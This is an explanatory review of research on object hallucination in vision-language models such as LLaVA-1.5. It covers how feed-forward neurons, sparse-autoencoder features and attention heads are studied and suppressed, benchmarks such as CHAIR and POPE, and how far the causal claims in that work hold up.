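# Neurons and object hallucination in vision-language models: explanations and suppression

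## What is object hallucination, and what counts as a neuron?

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Object hallucination occurs when the model names an object that is not in the image, or answers yes when a user asks whether it is there. In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, a photograph of a dining table with a cake, fruit, cookies and crackers on it. The model's description included utensils, among them a knife and a fork, but the photograph shows no fork. When the researchers asked whether there was a fork in the image, the model answered yes.

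They then weakened a single unit in the part of the model that processes the image, and the fork disappeared from the output. Several research groups now look for such units in vision-language models and weaken or strengthen them while the model runs. This requires access to the model's internal activations, so most of the work uses open models of 4 to 13 billion parameters, many of them from 2023 and 2024.

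### From photograph to word

The photograph passes through an image encoder, a connector and a language model, which outputs the word "fork". The image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the contents of the patch and its surroundings. Many open models use the image encoder from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The connector converts the patch vectors into vectors of the size the language model uses for words. In LLaVA-1.5, the connector is a small network that processes each patch separately. InstructBLIP, another open model from 2023, has a module that first condenses the picture into a short list of vectors.

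The language model receives the image vectors and the user's prompt as one sequence and writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It adds each token to the sequence before generating the next. When LLaVA-1.5 reached "fork", its input therefore included the image, the prompt, and its own words about utensils and a knife, and those words alone make "fork" a likely continuation.

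*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers usually train such a system. They train the encoder on images and the language model on text separately, align the two on pairs of images and captions, then fine-tune the result on instructions about images. The language model has therefore learned from text which objects belong on a dining table before it processes any images. The language prior is its tendency to predict a word from the text and its training data, whatever the image shows.

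Inside the language model each position in the sequence has its own vector, $h$, and each layer adds to that vector twice. Leaving out a rescaling step before each addition, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, write the update of layer $l$ as

$$\tilde h^{(l)} = h^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(h^{(l)})$$

$$h^{(l+1)} = \tilde h^{(l)} + \mathrm{FFN}^{(l)}(\tilde h^{(l)})$$

The first line is attention, the only step that moves information between positions, so any information about the photograph at the last position came through attention. The second line is the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the output layer scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the inner product of the vector at the last position and that token's direction $u$. Higher scores mean higher probabilities.

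Because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, a researcher can also pass the vector from a middle layer directly to the output layer and see which word scores highest at that depth. This technique, called the logit lens, gives an approximate reading because training doesn't require middle layers to produce vectors in the output layer's format.

### Inside the feed-forward layer

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, set out the gated form of the feed-forward layer, which most of the language models in question use. With the input vector $x$ as a row and σ as a fixed activation function, it is

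$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot (xW_{\text{up}}), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x) = aW_{\text{out}}$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, $x$ has 4,096 coordinates and the inner vector $a$ has 11,008. A neuron is one coordinate of $a$. The model has 32 layers, which makes 352,256 neurons, the total that Kim and colleagues give.

If $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, the layer's output is a plain sum over its neurons:

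$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

Training fixes $w_i$, the neuron's output direction. The activation $a_i$ changes from token to token and sets how much of that direction the neuron adds. The neuron's direct effect on the score of "fork" is $a_i$ times the inner product of $w_i$ with $u_{\text{fork}}$. If the activation is 2 and the inner product is 0.3, the neuron adds 0.6 to the score (ignoring the final rescaling). This multiplies the odds of "fork" against any word whose score the neuron doesn't change by about 1.8. A neuron in an early or middle layer also has indirect effects, because every later layer takes the altered vector as input, and these can be larger than the direct effect.

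Suppression means multiplying $a_i$ by a number below one, or setting it to zero, while the model runs. The activation can be negative, in which case the neuron pushes against its output direction and suppression weakens or removes that push. The effect of suppressing a neuron whose direction points towards "fork" therefore depends on the sign of its activation on the token in question.

In 2020, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in text-only models work as key-value memories. In Kim and colleagues' summary, the first matrix holds keys that detect patterns in the input, and the second holds values that make some words in the vocabulary more likely than others. On this view, a neuron is one entry in the memory. Its key might match text about a laid table that has just mentioned a knife, and its value might make "fork" more likely. In the gated form, each entry has two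 keys, one in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and one in $W_{\text{up}}$, and the activation is large only when the input's products with both keys are large. If language models store such associations in their feed-forward layers, the language prior may well arise there, as Guo and colleagues argue it does.

However, the wrong word alone does not show where the error began. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) report another fork that was not in the image, this time in a caption from an earlier generation of systems: "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork." They trained two helper models, one to predict objects from the image alone and one to predict the next word from the previous words alone. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text model predicted fork, spoon and bowl. The fork therefore seems to have come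 from the language prior. Among the variants of one system that they compared, those that hallucinated more also made errors that agreed more with the text model. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from 2023, where about half of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most common objects in the dataset.

But Lyu and colleagues trace the hallucinated fork in their example to the image encoder, which runs before the language model. Both accounts may be right, since the systems differ and an image encoder can learn to associate forks with cakes just as a language model can.

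### Other things that papers call neurons

The unit that Lyu and colleagues turned down is not a neuron in the sense above, although they call it one. It is a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Theirs takes a vector $v$ from the image encoder and computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}v - b)), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}z + b$$

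ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest values, here 20 out of about 65,000. Each coordinate of $z$ is a feature, and the researchers trained the network so that $\hat v$ comes close to $v$. The vision-language model does not need this network to run. To suppress a feature, a researcher has to encode the vector, change $z$, decode the changed $z$ and replace the original vector with the result.

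| Unit | What it is | Number in LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One coordinate of a feed-forward layer's inner vector | 352,256 |
| Feature | One coordinate of a sparse autoencoder's code | As many as the researcher chooses |
| Attention head | One of the parallel parts of an attention layer, which moves information from some positions to others | 1,024 |
| Feed-forward layer | The sum of all its neurons' contributions | 32 |

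These differences determine what an experiment can establish. Guo and colleagues, for instance, multiply the output of a whole feed-forward layer by a factor $1-\alpha$. By the sum above, this scales all 11,008 neurons in the layer equally. If errors fall, the layer matters, but we can't tell from the result which of its neurons matter.

Researchers turn to features because single neurons are often hard to interpret. A neuron may respond strongly both to cutlery and to something unrelated, such as railway signals. The usual explanation is that a model needs to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and a slight overlap between two concepts' directions does little harm if the concepts seldom occur together. A neuron whose input weights partly align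 with several of these directions will respond to all of them. A single concept can also be spread over many neurons. Neurons are still somewhat better candidates for study than the coordinates of $h$, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so training can favor giving individual neurons a function. But a researcher who zeroes a neuron to remove a hallucinated fork may also remove part of another concept, and may leave part of the fork's representation in place. Features are an attempt to recover the directions themselves, and how well a given dictionary of features does this has to be tested case by case.

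### Counting hallucinated objects

Rohrbach and colleagues proposed the standard measure for captions, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It consists of two scores:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one such object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

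The subscripts in $\text{CHAIR}_i$ and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ stand for instance and sentence. $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is computed over object mentions and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ over captions, and lower is better for both. The term "sentence" dates from 2018, when a caption was a single sentence. Current models write paragraphs, and one absent object anywhere in the paragraph makes the caption count as hallucinated.

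The images come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined objects of 80 kinds. A program finds the object words in each generated caption and maps synonyms to those kinds, so that "player" counts as a person and "hot dog" does not count as a dog. It then compares the objects mentioned with the outlined objects and with the captions people wrote for the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that with either source alone, the program marked correct words as hallucinations.

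In their opening example, a captioning system described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench. One of the three objects it mentions (person, cell phone, bench) is absent, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3. $\text{CHAIR}_s$, calculated over this one caption, is 1.

Suppose the annotators had listed four objects in the photograph: a person, a cell phone, a handbag and a car. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) defines recall, alongside the two CHAIR scores, as the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions. Here it is 2/4. Removing the bench from the caption lowers both CHAIR scores to zero and leaves recall at 2/4, which is the desired result. Shortening the caption to "A woman" also brings both CHAIR scores to zero, but recall falls to 1/4. If a paper doesn't report recall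 as well, a method that makes the model write less can therefore seem to fix hallucination.

CHAIR also depends heavily on the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked the first LLaVA model for "a short caption", 32.7% of its captions contained an absent object. When they asked for "a brief description", 62.7% did, and the average caption was about 40% longer. InstructBLIP scored below 4% with both prompts, but its captions averaged about eight words. Later work has settled on a rough convention. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses 500 random images from COCO's validation set and a limit of 512 new tokens, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) sets the same limit and asks the model to describe the image in detail. Comparing scores across papers still requires care, because the 500 images and the prompt can differ.

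The benchmark AMBER (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids COCO. It has 1,004 images, taken from test sets and copyright-free collections so that models would not have trained on them. Annotators listed everything visible in each image, including the carpet and the floor. Each description gets four scores: CHAIR; coverage, which corresponds to recall; Hal, which is 1 if the description contains any absent object; and Cog, which is the share of mentioned objects that appear on a list of likely false guesses that annotators drew up for that image.

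AMBER averages these scores over descriptions, which can give a different CHAIR from pooling all mentions. For example, if one caption mentions two objects, one of them absent from the image, and another mentions eight objects, all present, pooling gives 1/10 and averaging gives 1/4.

The benchmark's first results also show why one measure is not enough. A smaller share of the objects named by GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model, were absent from the image than of those named by the open model CogVLM (4.6% against 5.6%), yet more of GPT-4V's descriptions contained at least one absent object (30.7% against 23.6%). GPT-4V's coverage, the share of objects present that it named, was ten points higher, and naming more objects gave it more chances to make a mistake.

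POPE, which Li and colleagues introduced, does away with captions. It asks "Is there a chair in the image?" and takes a yes or a no. Half the questions concern objects that are present. For the other half, the benchmark picks absent objects in one of these ways:

- in the random setting, it draws any object that is not in the image;
- in the popular setting, it takes the objects most frequent in the whole dataset that this image lacks;
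- in the adversarial setting, it takes the absent objects that most often occur together with what the image does show, such as a fork for a laid table.

Each setting has 500 images with six questions each. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports a total of 27,000 questions across COCO and two further datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA. InstructBLIP answered 88.7% of the random questions correctly, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones, which is the order of difficulty one would expect from a language prior.

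The main score is usually F1, which combines precision (how many of the yes answers are right) with recall (how many of the present objects get a yes). A model that answers yes to everything gets 66.7, so an F1 in the high sixties is little better than that. Several models from early 2023 scored in this range. AMBER also has yes-or-no questions, but it computes recall on those whose true answer is no, so its recall is the share of false suggestions that the model rejects.

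Li and colleagues checked whether two models' yes-or-no answers about objects matched what the models wrote in captions without being asked about those objects. InstructBLIP had answered no for 1,303 objects, and its captions mentioned none of them. MiniGPT-4, another open model from 2023, had answered no for 1,445, and its captions mentioned 5. The agreement is good, but Li and colleagues chose these two models because their answers were fairly balanced between yes and no.

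### Three kinds of claim about a unit

The weakest claim about a unit is that it predicts the error. Kim and colleagues, for example, train a simple classifier on the activations of selected neurons to tell whether a word in the text matches anything in the image. Such a classifier can work well even if the rest of the model doesn't use those neurons, just as a barometer can predict rain without causing it.

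A stronger claim is that changing the unit changes the error. To test this, Kim and colleagues set 900 neurons to zero, the top 100 in each of nine middle layers, and compare the model's answers with those it gives when 900 random neurons are set to zero instead. They need this comparison because any large enough disturbance will alter some answers. Even if the selected neurons have a clearly different effect, zeroing them may only have made the model more inclined to answer no. For example, a model might at first answer yes for 95 of 100 present objects and 40 of 100 absent ones, an accuracy of 77.5%. If an intervention reduces those counts to 85 and 20, accuracy rises to 82.5% and F1 also rises, but the model now denies ten more objects that are present. Accuracy and F1 alone can't distinguish this shift from a repair of whatever produced the false objects.

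The strongest claim is that the behaviour is localized, meaning that it depends on these particular neurons rather than on many interchangeable ones. Random neurons are too weak a comparison for testing this, because many of them are nearly silent on any given token. A fair comparison uses other sets of neurons of the same size, from the same layers and with similar activity. If suppressing several such sets reduces the error equally well, the error is not localized in any one of them. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because other neurons may compensate for the silenced ones.

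By this standard, the fork on the dining table supports the second claim for one photograph, because the hallucinated fork disappeared when Lyu and colleagues turned down a feature of the encoder. To support the third claim, they would also have to show that the fork remains when they turn down other encoder features, or neurons further along in the language model.

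## Do feed-forward layers in the language model override the image?

The language-prior explanation is that the language model receives the evidence from the image intact but then overrides it. On this account, the vector at the last position favours a word for something on the table, such as "plate", partway through the layers. Later layers then boost words that usually go with a laid table and a knife, and "fork" overtakes "plate" before the model writes the word. If this is right, weakening whatever boosted "fork" should restore the correct answer.

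### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

The logit lens can check part of this, because a correct word should lead in the middle layers and fall behind near the output. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM can see?*, collected objects that LLaVA-1.5 had hallucinated in descriptions of 500 COCO images, and fed the text before each one back into the model. They kept the cases where at least one correct word was still among the likely choices at the output. A correct word clearly beat the hallucinated one mostly in layers 20 to 28, out of 32. In one example, "umbrella" had a high probability from layer 18 and dropped sharply from layer 30, about where the wrong word "bird" rose.

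They then ran the model without the image. The hallucinated word was among the likely choices 91% of the time, as one would expect if it came from a language prior. But the likely choices are the smallest set of words that together hold 90% of the probability, and without an image this set can be large and may include many correct words too. The selection of cases also favours the explanation, because it excludes cases where the model never had a correct word among its candidates.

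Newer models show a similar reversal. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, tested five models, from InstructBLIP to Qwen3-VL-8B, on images paired with a false statement, such as a red car and the claim that the car is blue. At each layer they compared the probability of the answer the image supports with that of the answer the text supports:

$$\text{MDR}^{(l)} = \log \frac{P^{(l)}(\text{answer from the image})}{P^{(l)}(\text{answer from the text})}$$

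This analysis includes only questions that a model got right five times out of five when the text agreed with the image. When LLaVA-1.6 repeated the false statement, the average score was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones. The score was lower after the sharpest change in the prediction than before it in 85% of these failures, and higher in 89% of the cases where the model resisted the false statement. The positive scores in the earlier layers are more informative than the 85%, because a model that gives the text's answer has to end with a negative score.

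Here a sentence in the prompt overrides the image, whereas a language prior comes from training. But Li, Cheng and colleagues also built a correction that helped on questions with no misleading text. It finds the layer where the prediction changes most and mixes that layer's scores back into the output. The mixing weight is the probability of the top word at that layer, multiplied by the fraction of that probability lost by the last layer. If "no" had a probability of 0.8 at the chosen layer and 0.2 at the end, the weight is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. On POPE, the correction raised F1 from 82.2 to 84.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 88.5 to 91.6 for Qwen3-VL, so the last layers seem to lose some correct answers about objects.

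The image can also override memorised knowledge in the late layers. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) used images that contradict what models have memorised, such as the colour of a familiar object. When the prompt asked for the usual colour, the memorised answer rose in the middle to late layers, but the colour in the picture, which was the wrong answer, overtook it in the final ones. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that parts of objects became harder to identify in the last two or three layers of every model it tested, and suggested language priors as one possible reason. Late layers evidently change answers, but whether they shift them towards the image or towards memorised knowledge depends on the task.

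### The encoder's share of the error

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many errors begin in the language model by comparing it with the image encoder. They took the POPE questions from the random setting on COCO images that LLaVA-1.5 answered wrongly, and checked whether its CLIP image encoder could have answered them. CLIP also has a text encoder, so they turned each question into the caption "A photo of a [object]" and used the cosine similarity between the caption's vector and the image's vector to decide whether the object was there. This method answered 83% of the questions correctly. Ren and colleagues concluded that the encoder detects the objects and that hallucinations come mainly from the language model's priors.

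The published scores allow a closer look, and it changes the result. On these 3,000 questions, LLaVA-1.5 had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 72.8%, which implies about 408 present objects that it denied and only about 93 absent objects that it affirmed. About four fifths of the "hallucinations" were therefore failures to report something that was there. A procedure that always answered "present" would have been right on 81% of them. The CLIP procedure's own precision (83.7%) and recall (98.3%) imply the following approximate counts:

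| LLaVA-1.5's error | Number of errors | CLIP procedure right |
|---|---|---|
| Denied an object that is present | 408 | 401 |
| Affirmed an object that is absent | 93 | 15 |

When the full model named an object that wasn't there, the CLIP procedure made the same mistake about five times out of six. A stricter similarity threshold might have avoided more of these mistakes, but it would also have missed more objects that were present. The experiment is good evidence that the encoder contained information about objects the full model missed, but it gives no reason to rule out the encoder as a source of the hallucinated ones.

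Ren and colleagues also gave the same questions to LLaVA-1.5 with the image and to its language model with the text alone. They compared the next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence averaged 1.20 where LLaVA-1.5 had answered correctly and 0.46 where it had not, so the image had changed the probabilities less when the model was wrong.

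That fits an override by the language prior, but weak visual evidence would produce the same numbers. Suppose a fork-shaped shadow leaves the encoder's output ambiguous. The language model then gets little information from the image, so its answer stays close to what it would have guessed from the text and is often wrong. The language prior hasn't overridden anything here, because the image provided no clear evidence. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how strong the visual evidence was before the language model processed it, but the divergence is computed only at the output.

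Ren and colleagues' remedy works on the output too. If $l_m$ is the vector of word scores with the image and $l_u$ the vector without it, NoLan picks the next word using

$$l_m + \alpha\,(l_m - l_u)$$

The simpler of its two versions sets α to 1. If "fork" scores 5 with or without the image, while "plate" scores 4.5 with the image and 3 without it, the corrected scores are 5 for "fork" and 6 for "plate", so "plate" now ranks higher. The other version raises α when the distributions with and without the image are close, on the grounds that hallucinations are more common in such cases. This second version increased LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the COCO questions from 83.3% to 87.1% in the random setting and from 79.0% to 83.8% in the adversarial setting.

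Some of these gains may come from making the model's choices more decisive rather than from removing a language prior. In the uncorrected runs, the model drew its answer at random according to the probabilities. If the text-only scores for "yes" and "no" are equal, NoLan with α = 1 doubles the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. A model that gave the right answer 70% of the time would then give it about 84% of the time, with no prior removed. When Guo and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 on the same kind of questions and always took the most probable word, it got 88.5% right in the random setting and 85.1% in the adversarial one, slightly more than NoLan in both. This comparison is rough because the two papers may have used different prompts. A fair test of the prior would compare NoLan with equally decisive decoding.

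### Splitting each layer in two

None of this separates feed-forward layers from attention. Guo and colleagues did that in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. They applied the logit lens before and after each of a layer's two additions, attention's (from $h$ to $\tilde h$) and the feed-forward layer's. For a candidate answer $t$, attention's contribution at layer $l$ is the change in that answer's score:

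$$\Delta_{\text{Attn}}^{(l)}(t) = \text{score}_t(\tilde h^{(l)}) - \text{score}_t(h^{(l)})$$

The feed-forward contribution is the same difference taken across the next addition. Since the right answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no, they combined the two into a correct-direction score:

$$C^{(l)} = \Delta^{(l)}(t_{\text{correct}}) - \Delta^{(l)}(t_{\text{incorrect}})$$

A positive value means that the component moved the prediction towards the right answer. For example, suppose the image contains no fork, so the right answer is "no". Before a feed-forward layer, "no" scores 2.0 and "yes" scores 1.5. Afterwards, "no" scores 2.1 and "yes" scores 2.6. The layer added 0.1 to "no" and 1.1 to "yes", so $C$ is −1.0, and the wrong answer now leads by 0.5.

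Guo and colleagues computed this for 50 questions from POPE's adversarial setting, of which the model answered 40 correctly and 10 wrongly. They summed the scores over layers and averaged them over questions:

| Component | 40 correct answers | 10 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Feed-forward, all layers | +1.7 | −2.0 |
| Feed-forward, layers 16 to 22 | +8.4 | −3.5 |
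| Feed-forward, layer 18 alone | +6.0 | −2.4 |

Attention pushed towards the right answer by similar amounts whether the model was right or wrong. Feed-forward layers 16 to 22 pushed towards the right answer when the model was right and away from it when the model was wrong. They inferred that attention gathers the visual evidence and that these feed-forward layers are the source of the language prior that overrides it. They also found that the probability of the correct answer drifted down in later layers when the model hallucinated, consistent with the reversals described above.

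### Does the score identify a language prior?

Ten errors is a small sample for this conclusion. If eight of them scored zero and two scored −17.5, the average would still be −3.5. The type of error also matters. Guo and colleagues' accuracy and F1 scores imply that in the adversarial setting, roughly 70% of LLaVA-1.5's errors on COCO images are denials of objects that are present, while roughly 70% of its errors on A-OKVQA images are false yes answers. A language prior that leads the model to report a fork because there is a table would explain the false yes answers, but it is a weaker explanation for the denials.

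Some of the contrast in the table was also bound to appear. Each logit lens reading starts where the previous one ended, so the contributions add up to the total change in the margin between the right and the wrong answer, which is +2.9 for correct answers and −1.2 for wrong ones. The margin must end positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one, so some component had to differ between the groups. The experiment shows that 0.4 of the difference is in attention and 3.7 is in the feed-forward layers.

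Subtracting the band's contribution from the feed-forward total shows that the feed-forward layers outside layers 16 to 22 contributed −6.7 when the model was right and +1.5 when it was wrong. They worked against the band in both cases. This may be partly a side effect of the rescaling before the output layer. As later layers add to the vector and lengthen it, rescaling shrinks the margin built up earlier, and this shrinkage appears as a negative contribution from the later layers. Either way, the large numbers for the band overstate its effect on the final answer.

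The more serious difficulty is that the band contributes +8.4 towards correct answers when the model is right, which is not what one would expect from a component that mainly supplies guesses based on text. Another reading fits the table about as well. In this reading, attention brings information about the image to the last position in a form that doesn't yet favour "yes" or "no", and the feed-forward layers in the band convert it into one of those words. They push hard towards the right answer when the information is good, and towards the wrong one when it is poor or misleading. The logit lens attributes the whole push to these layers because the vector first points towards a word there, but the fault could lie in attention or in the encoder.

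*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorted feed-forward neurons by what activates them and found that some respond strongly to image tokens and hardly at all to text, some do the opposite, and some respond to the same concept in both. The model may have learned to associate forks with tables from text, as a language prior, but it may also have learned this from captioned photographs during the training that joined the encoder to the language model. The correct-direction score would be the same either way.

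Testing the model without the image would help decide between these readings. If layers 16 to 22 push towards "yes" because forks go with laid tables, they should push about as hard when the model is given the question and the words "a laid table" but no image. If the push disappears, or changes with small edits to the image, the layers were responding to something in the image. The same comparison on questions the model answers correctly would show how much of the +8.4 depends on the image.

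### Turning down layer 18

Guo and colleagues' intervention, which they call FADE, provides some causal evidence. It reduces the feed-forward contribution at a chosen layer by a fraction α:

$$h^{(l+1)} = \tilde h^{(l)} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{FFN}^{(l)}(\tilde h^{(l)})$$

For POPE, the researchers chose layer 18 and α = 0.6, which keeps 40% of that layer's feed-forward output. All other layers run unchanged. The method requires no training or second run of the model, and it takes about 3% more time.

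Averaged over COCO, GQA and A-OKVQA, F1 rose slightly with this change, from 85.97 to 86.31. If the contributions in the table simply added up, many correct answers would have flipped, because removing 60% of layer 18's +6.0 takes away 3.6, more than the +2.9 that the average correct answer gained over all the layers. Later layers must compensate for most of the loss, or the rescaling must absorb it. The correct-direction score, which was computed in order to change the layer, is therefore a poor guide to what happens when the layer is changed.

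The small gain also isn't specific to the band. At α = 0.5, Guo and colleagues tried every layer from 14 to 22. Layer 18 gave the best F1, 86.22, but layer 14, outside the band, gave 86.20. Layers 17, 19, 20 and 22, all inside the band, scored below the unmodified model. The best and worst layers are less than half a point apart, and the researchers chose the setting by its results on the same benchmark they report. They still interpret the pattern as support for a concentration around layer 18.

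Captions are a harder test of the claim. When Guo and colleagues completely removed the feed-forward output of layer 20, the layer they chose for this task, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.8% to 46.6%. Removing layer 18's output instead raised the share to 54.0%, and removing layer 16's raised it to 60.0%. A layer can carry a language prior and also help prevent hallucination, so these increases don't refute the account. But they show that removing the output of a layer in the critical band can make hallucination worse, and that the layer with the most negative effect in the yes-or-no analysis isn't the one to remove when the model writes a description.

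Other work disagrees about the depth. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that when the same model wrote captions, correct words were still ahead between layers 20 and 28, by which point most of Guo and colleagues' band has already run. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) located components linked to hallucination mainly in early layers and at the boundaries of the network, and components that tie the answer to the image in the middle to late layers. Some of the disagreement may arise because yes-or-no questions differ from captions, but if a single band of layers overrode the image, the studies should agree more closely on where it is.

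### From layers to neurons

Because FADE scales a whole layer, its results can't tell us which neurons to suppress. To find a language-prior neuron for "fork", one could run the model twice on the same text, once with the photograph and once without it, and record each neuron's activation just before the model writes the word. A candidate would have to meet these conditions:

- its activation is about the same in both runs, so it doesn't depend on the picture;
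- its direct effect on the score of "fork" is clearly positive;
- suppressing it removes the false fork, and suppressing other neurons of similar activity in the same layer does not.

The first condition alone would select thousands of neurons that deal with grammar or punctuation. Testing it requires a prompt with its image missing, which is unlike most of what the model saw in training, so a blank or unrelated picture would be a useful second comparison. The second condition would miss neurons that make "fork" more likely only indirectly, through later layers.

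A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that does this for vision-language models, though several come close. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* compares runs with and without the image, but it uses the vector after the last layer, which already mixes the contributions of all neurons. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) ranks individual neurons in the language model. It triggers the same fact through text, through an image and through both, scores each neuron's contribution, and takes the top 50, 100 or 1,000 in each condition. However, it aims to edit what a model knows about an entity, and a neuron that helps recall a fact from text does not necessarily put a false object into a caption. Lyu and colleagues suppress individual units, but these are features of the image encoder.

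The evidence for the feed-forward account covers only whole layers, and research on text-only language models is mixed on whether the effect could be traced to individual neurons. *H-Neurons* (2025) compared activations between faithful and hallucinated answers and used a sparse classifier, which relies on as few inputs as possible, to pick out the most predictive neurons. Those neurons also predicted errors on other kinds of question, including questions about things that don't exist. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) also ranked feed-forward neurons by how well they predict factual errors, but it included random sets of neurons for comparison. The ranking helped when very few neurons were used, but random sets were competitive at larger sizes, which suggests that the signal is spread over many neurons. If the language prior in a vision-language model is spread out in the same way, there may be no small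 group of neurons that could be suppressed to remove the fork without changing the rest of the description.

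## Are attention heads more to blame than feed-forward neurons?

A rival explanation is that hallucinated objects come mainly from attention, the step that brings information about the image and earlier text to the last position. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the layers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 one at a time and measured how much less likely its hallucinated words became. On average, removing an attention layer had 3.5 times the effect of removing a feed-forward layer, although the attention layers have half as many parameters.

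### Removing one module at a time

The model first described 1,500 COCO images, and the researchers marked each object it named that was not in the annotations. They then set the output of one module $c$ to zero, left the rest of the model running, and fed it the same text again. The module's influence score is the average drop in probability over the $m$ hallucinated words:

$$I_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t}\left[P(y_t) - P_{\setminus c}(y_t)\right]$$

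If "fork" has a probability of 0.60 in the intact model and removing the attention block in layer 15 lowers it to 0.25, that block scores 0.35 for the word.

The 3.5 doesn't show that attention is more to blame for errors in particular, because the score leaves out real objects. Without an attention layer, the last position receives less information of every kind, so the probability of "cake", which is in the photograph, may fall as far as that of "fork". Averaging can also hide large effects, because positive and negative scores can cancel out. If removing one feed-forward layer lowers the probability of "fork" by 0.2 and removing another raises it by 0.2, the average is zero. Guo and colleagues did find feed-forward layers with opposite effects in this model, though on yes-or-no questions.

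Yang and colleagues corrected the first problem for single attention heads by subtracting each head's influence on real objects from its influence on hallucinated ones. They called the heads with the highest difference "hallucination heads". Most of the top 20 of 1,024 heads are in the middle and later layers.

A head assigns a weight to every earlier position and passes on a weighted mix of their contents. The hallucination heads gave the text 4.75 times as much weight as the image, while heads at the other end of the ranking divided their weight more evenly. The top hallucination head also weighted the text much as the same head does in Vicuna, the text-only language model from which LLaVA-1.5 was built (a cosine similarity of 0.84, against 0.63 for the head at the bottom of the ranking). This suggests that these heads kept the attention patterns they had before the model was trained on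 images. But giving most weight to text isn't enough to make a head a hallucination head, since one head in layer 31 also does this and has no particular influence on hallucinated words.

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first works while the model writes. Whenever one of the 20 heads puts more than 40% of its attention weight on text, it sets that head's text weights to zero. The second retrains 30 hallucination heads and the output layer for 200 steps, with a penalty on attention to text. The table gives the results on 500 COCO images, along with two comparisons for the retraining.

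| Change to LLaVA-1.5 | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among all mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 13.3% |
| Text weights of 20 hallucination heads set to zero when high | 29.6% | 8.0% |
| Retraining of 30 hallucination heads | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| Retraining of 30 random heads | 54.4% | 15.7% |
| Retraining of all parameters | 56.3% | 15.6% |

The second row shows the reduction of "up to 1.7x" in the paper's abstract. That reduction depends on correcting the score for real objects. When the researchers chose the 20 heads by the uncorrected score, 41.8% of captions still contained an absent object. The comparison between attention and feed-forward layers uses that uncorrected score.

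The same remedy helped other models less, lowering hallucination from 40.6% to 35.2% in MiniGPT-4 and from 23.2% to 20.4% in the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6. Side effects are harder to judge because the main results don't include recall. Human raters scored the quality of LLaVA-1.5's captions slightly lower with the first remedy (3.85 out of 5, down from 3.99) and about the same with retraining.

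### Fewer errors or shorter captions?

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, measured recall as well as hallucination. They looked for heads in LLaVA-1.5 whose attention to the image dropped around hallucinated words. They then removed these candidates one at a time and selected the 32 whose removal most changed the probability of those words. They trained a small add-on for these heads to favor human captions over the model's own hallucinated ones, and lowered the scores of object words whenever these heads' attention to the image was low. On 400 new images, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 37.0% to 23.0%. Recall also fell, from 78% to 70%, and average caption length fell from 61 words to 30.

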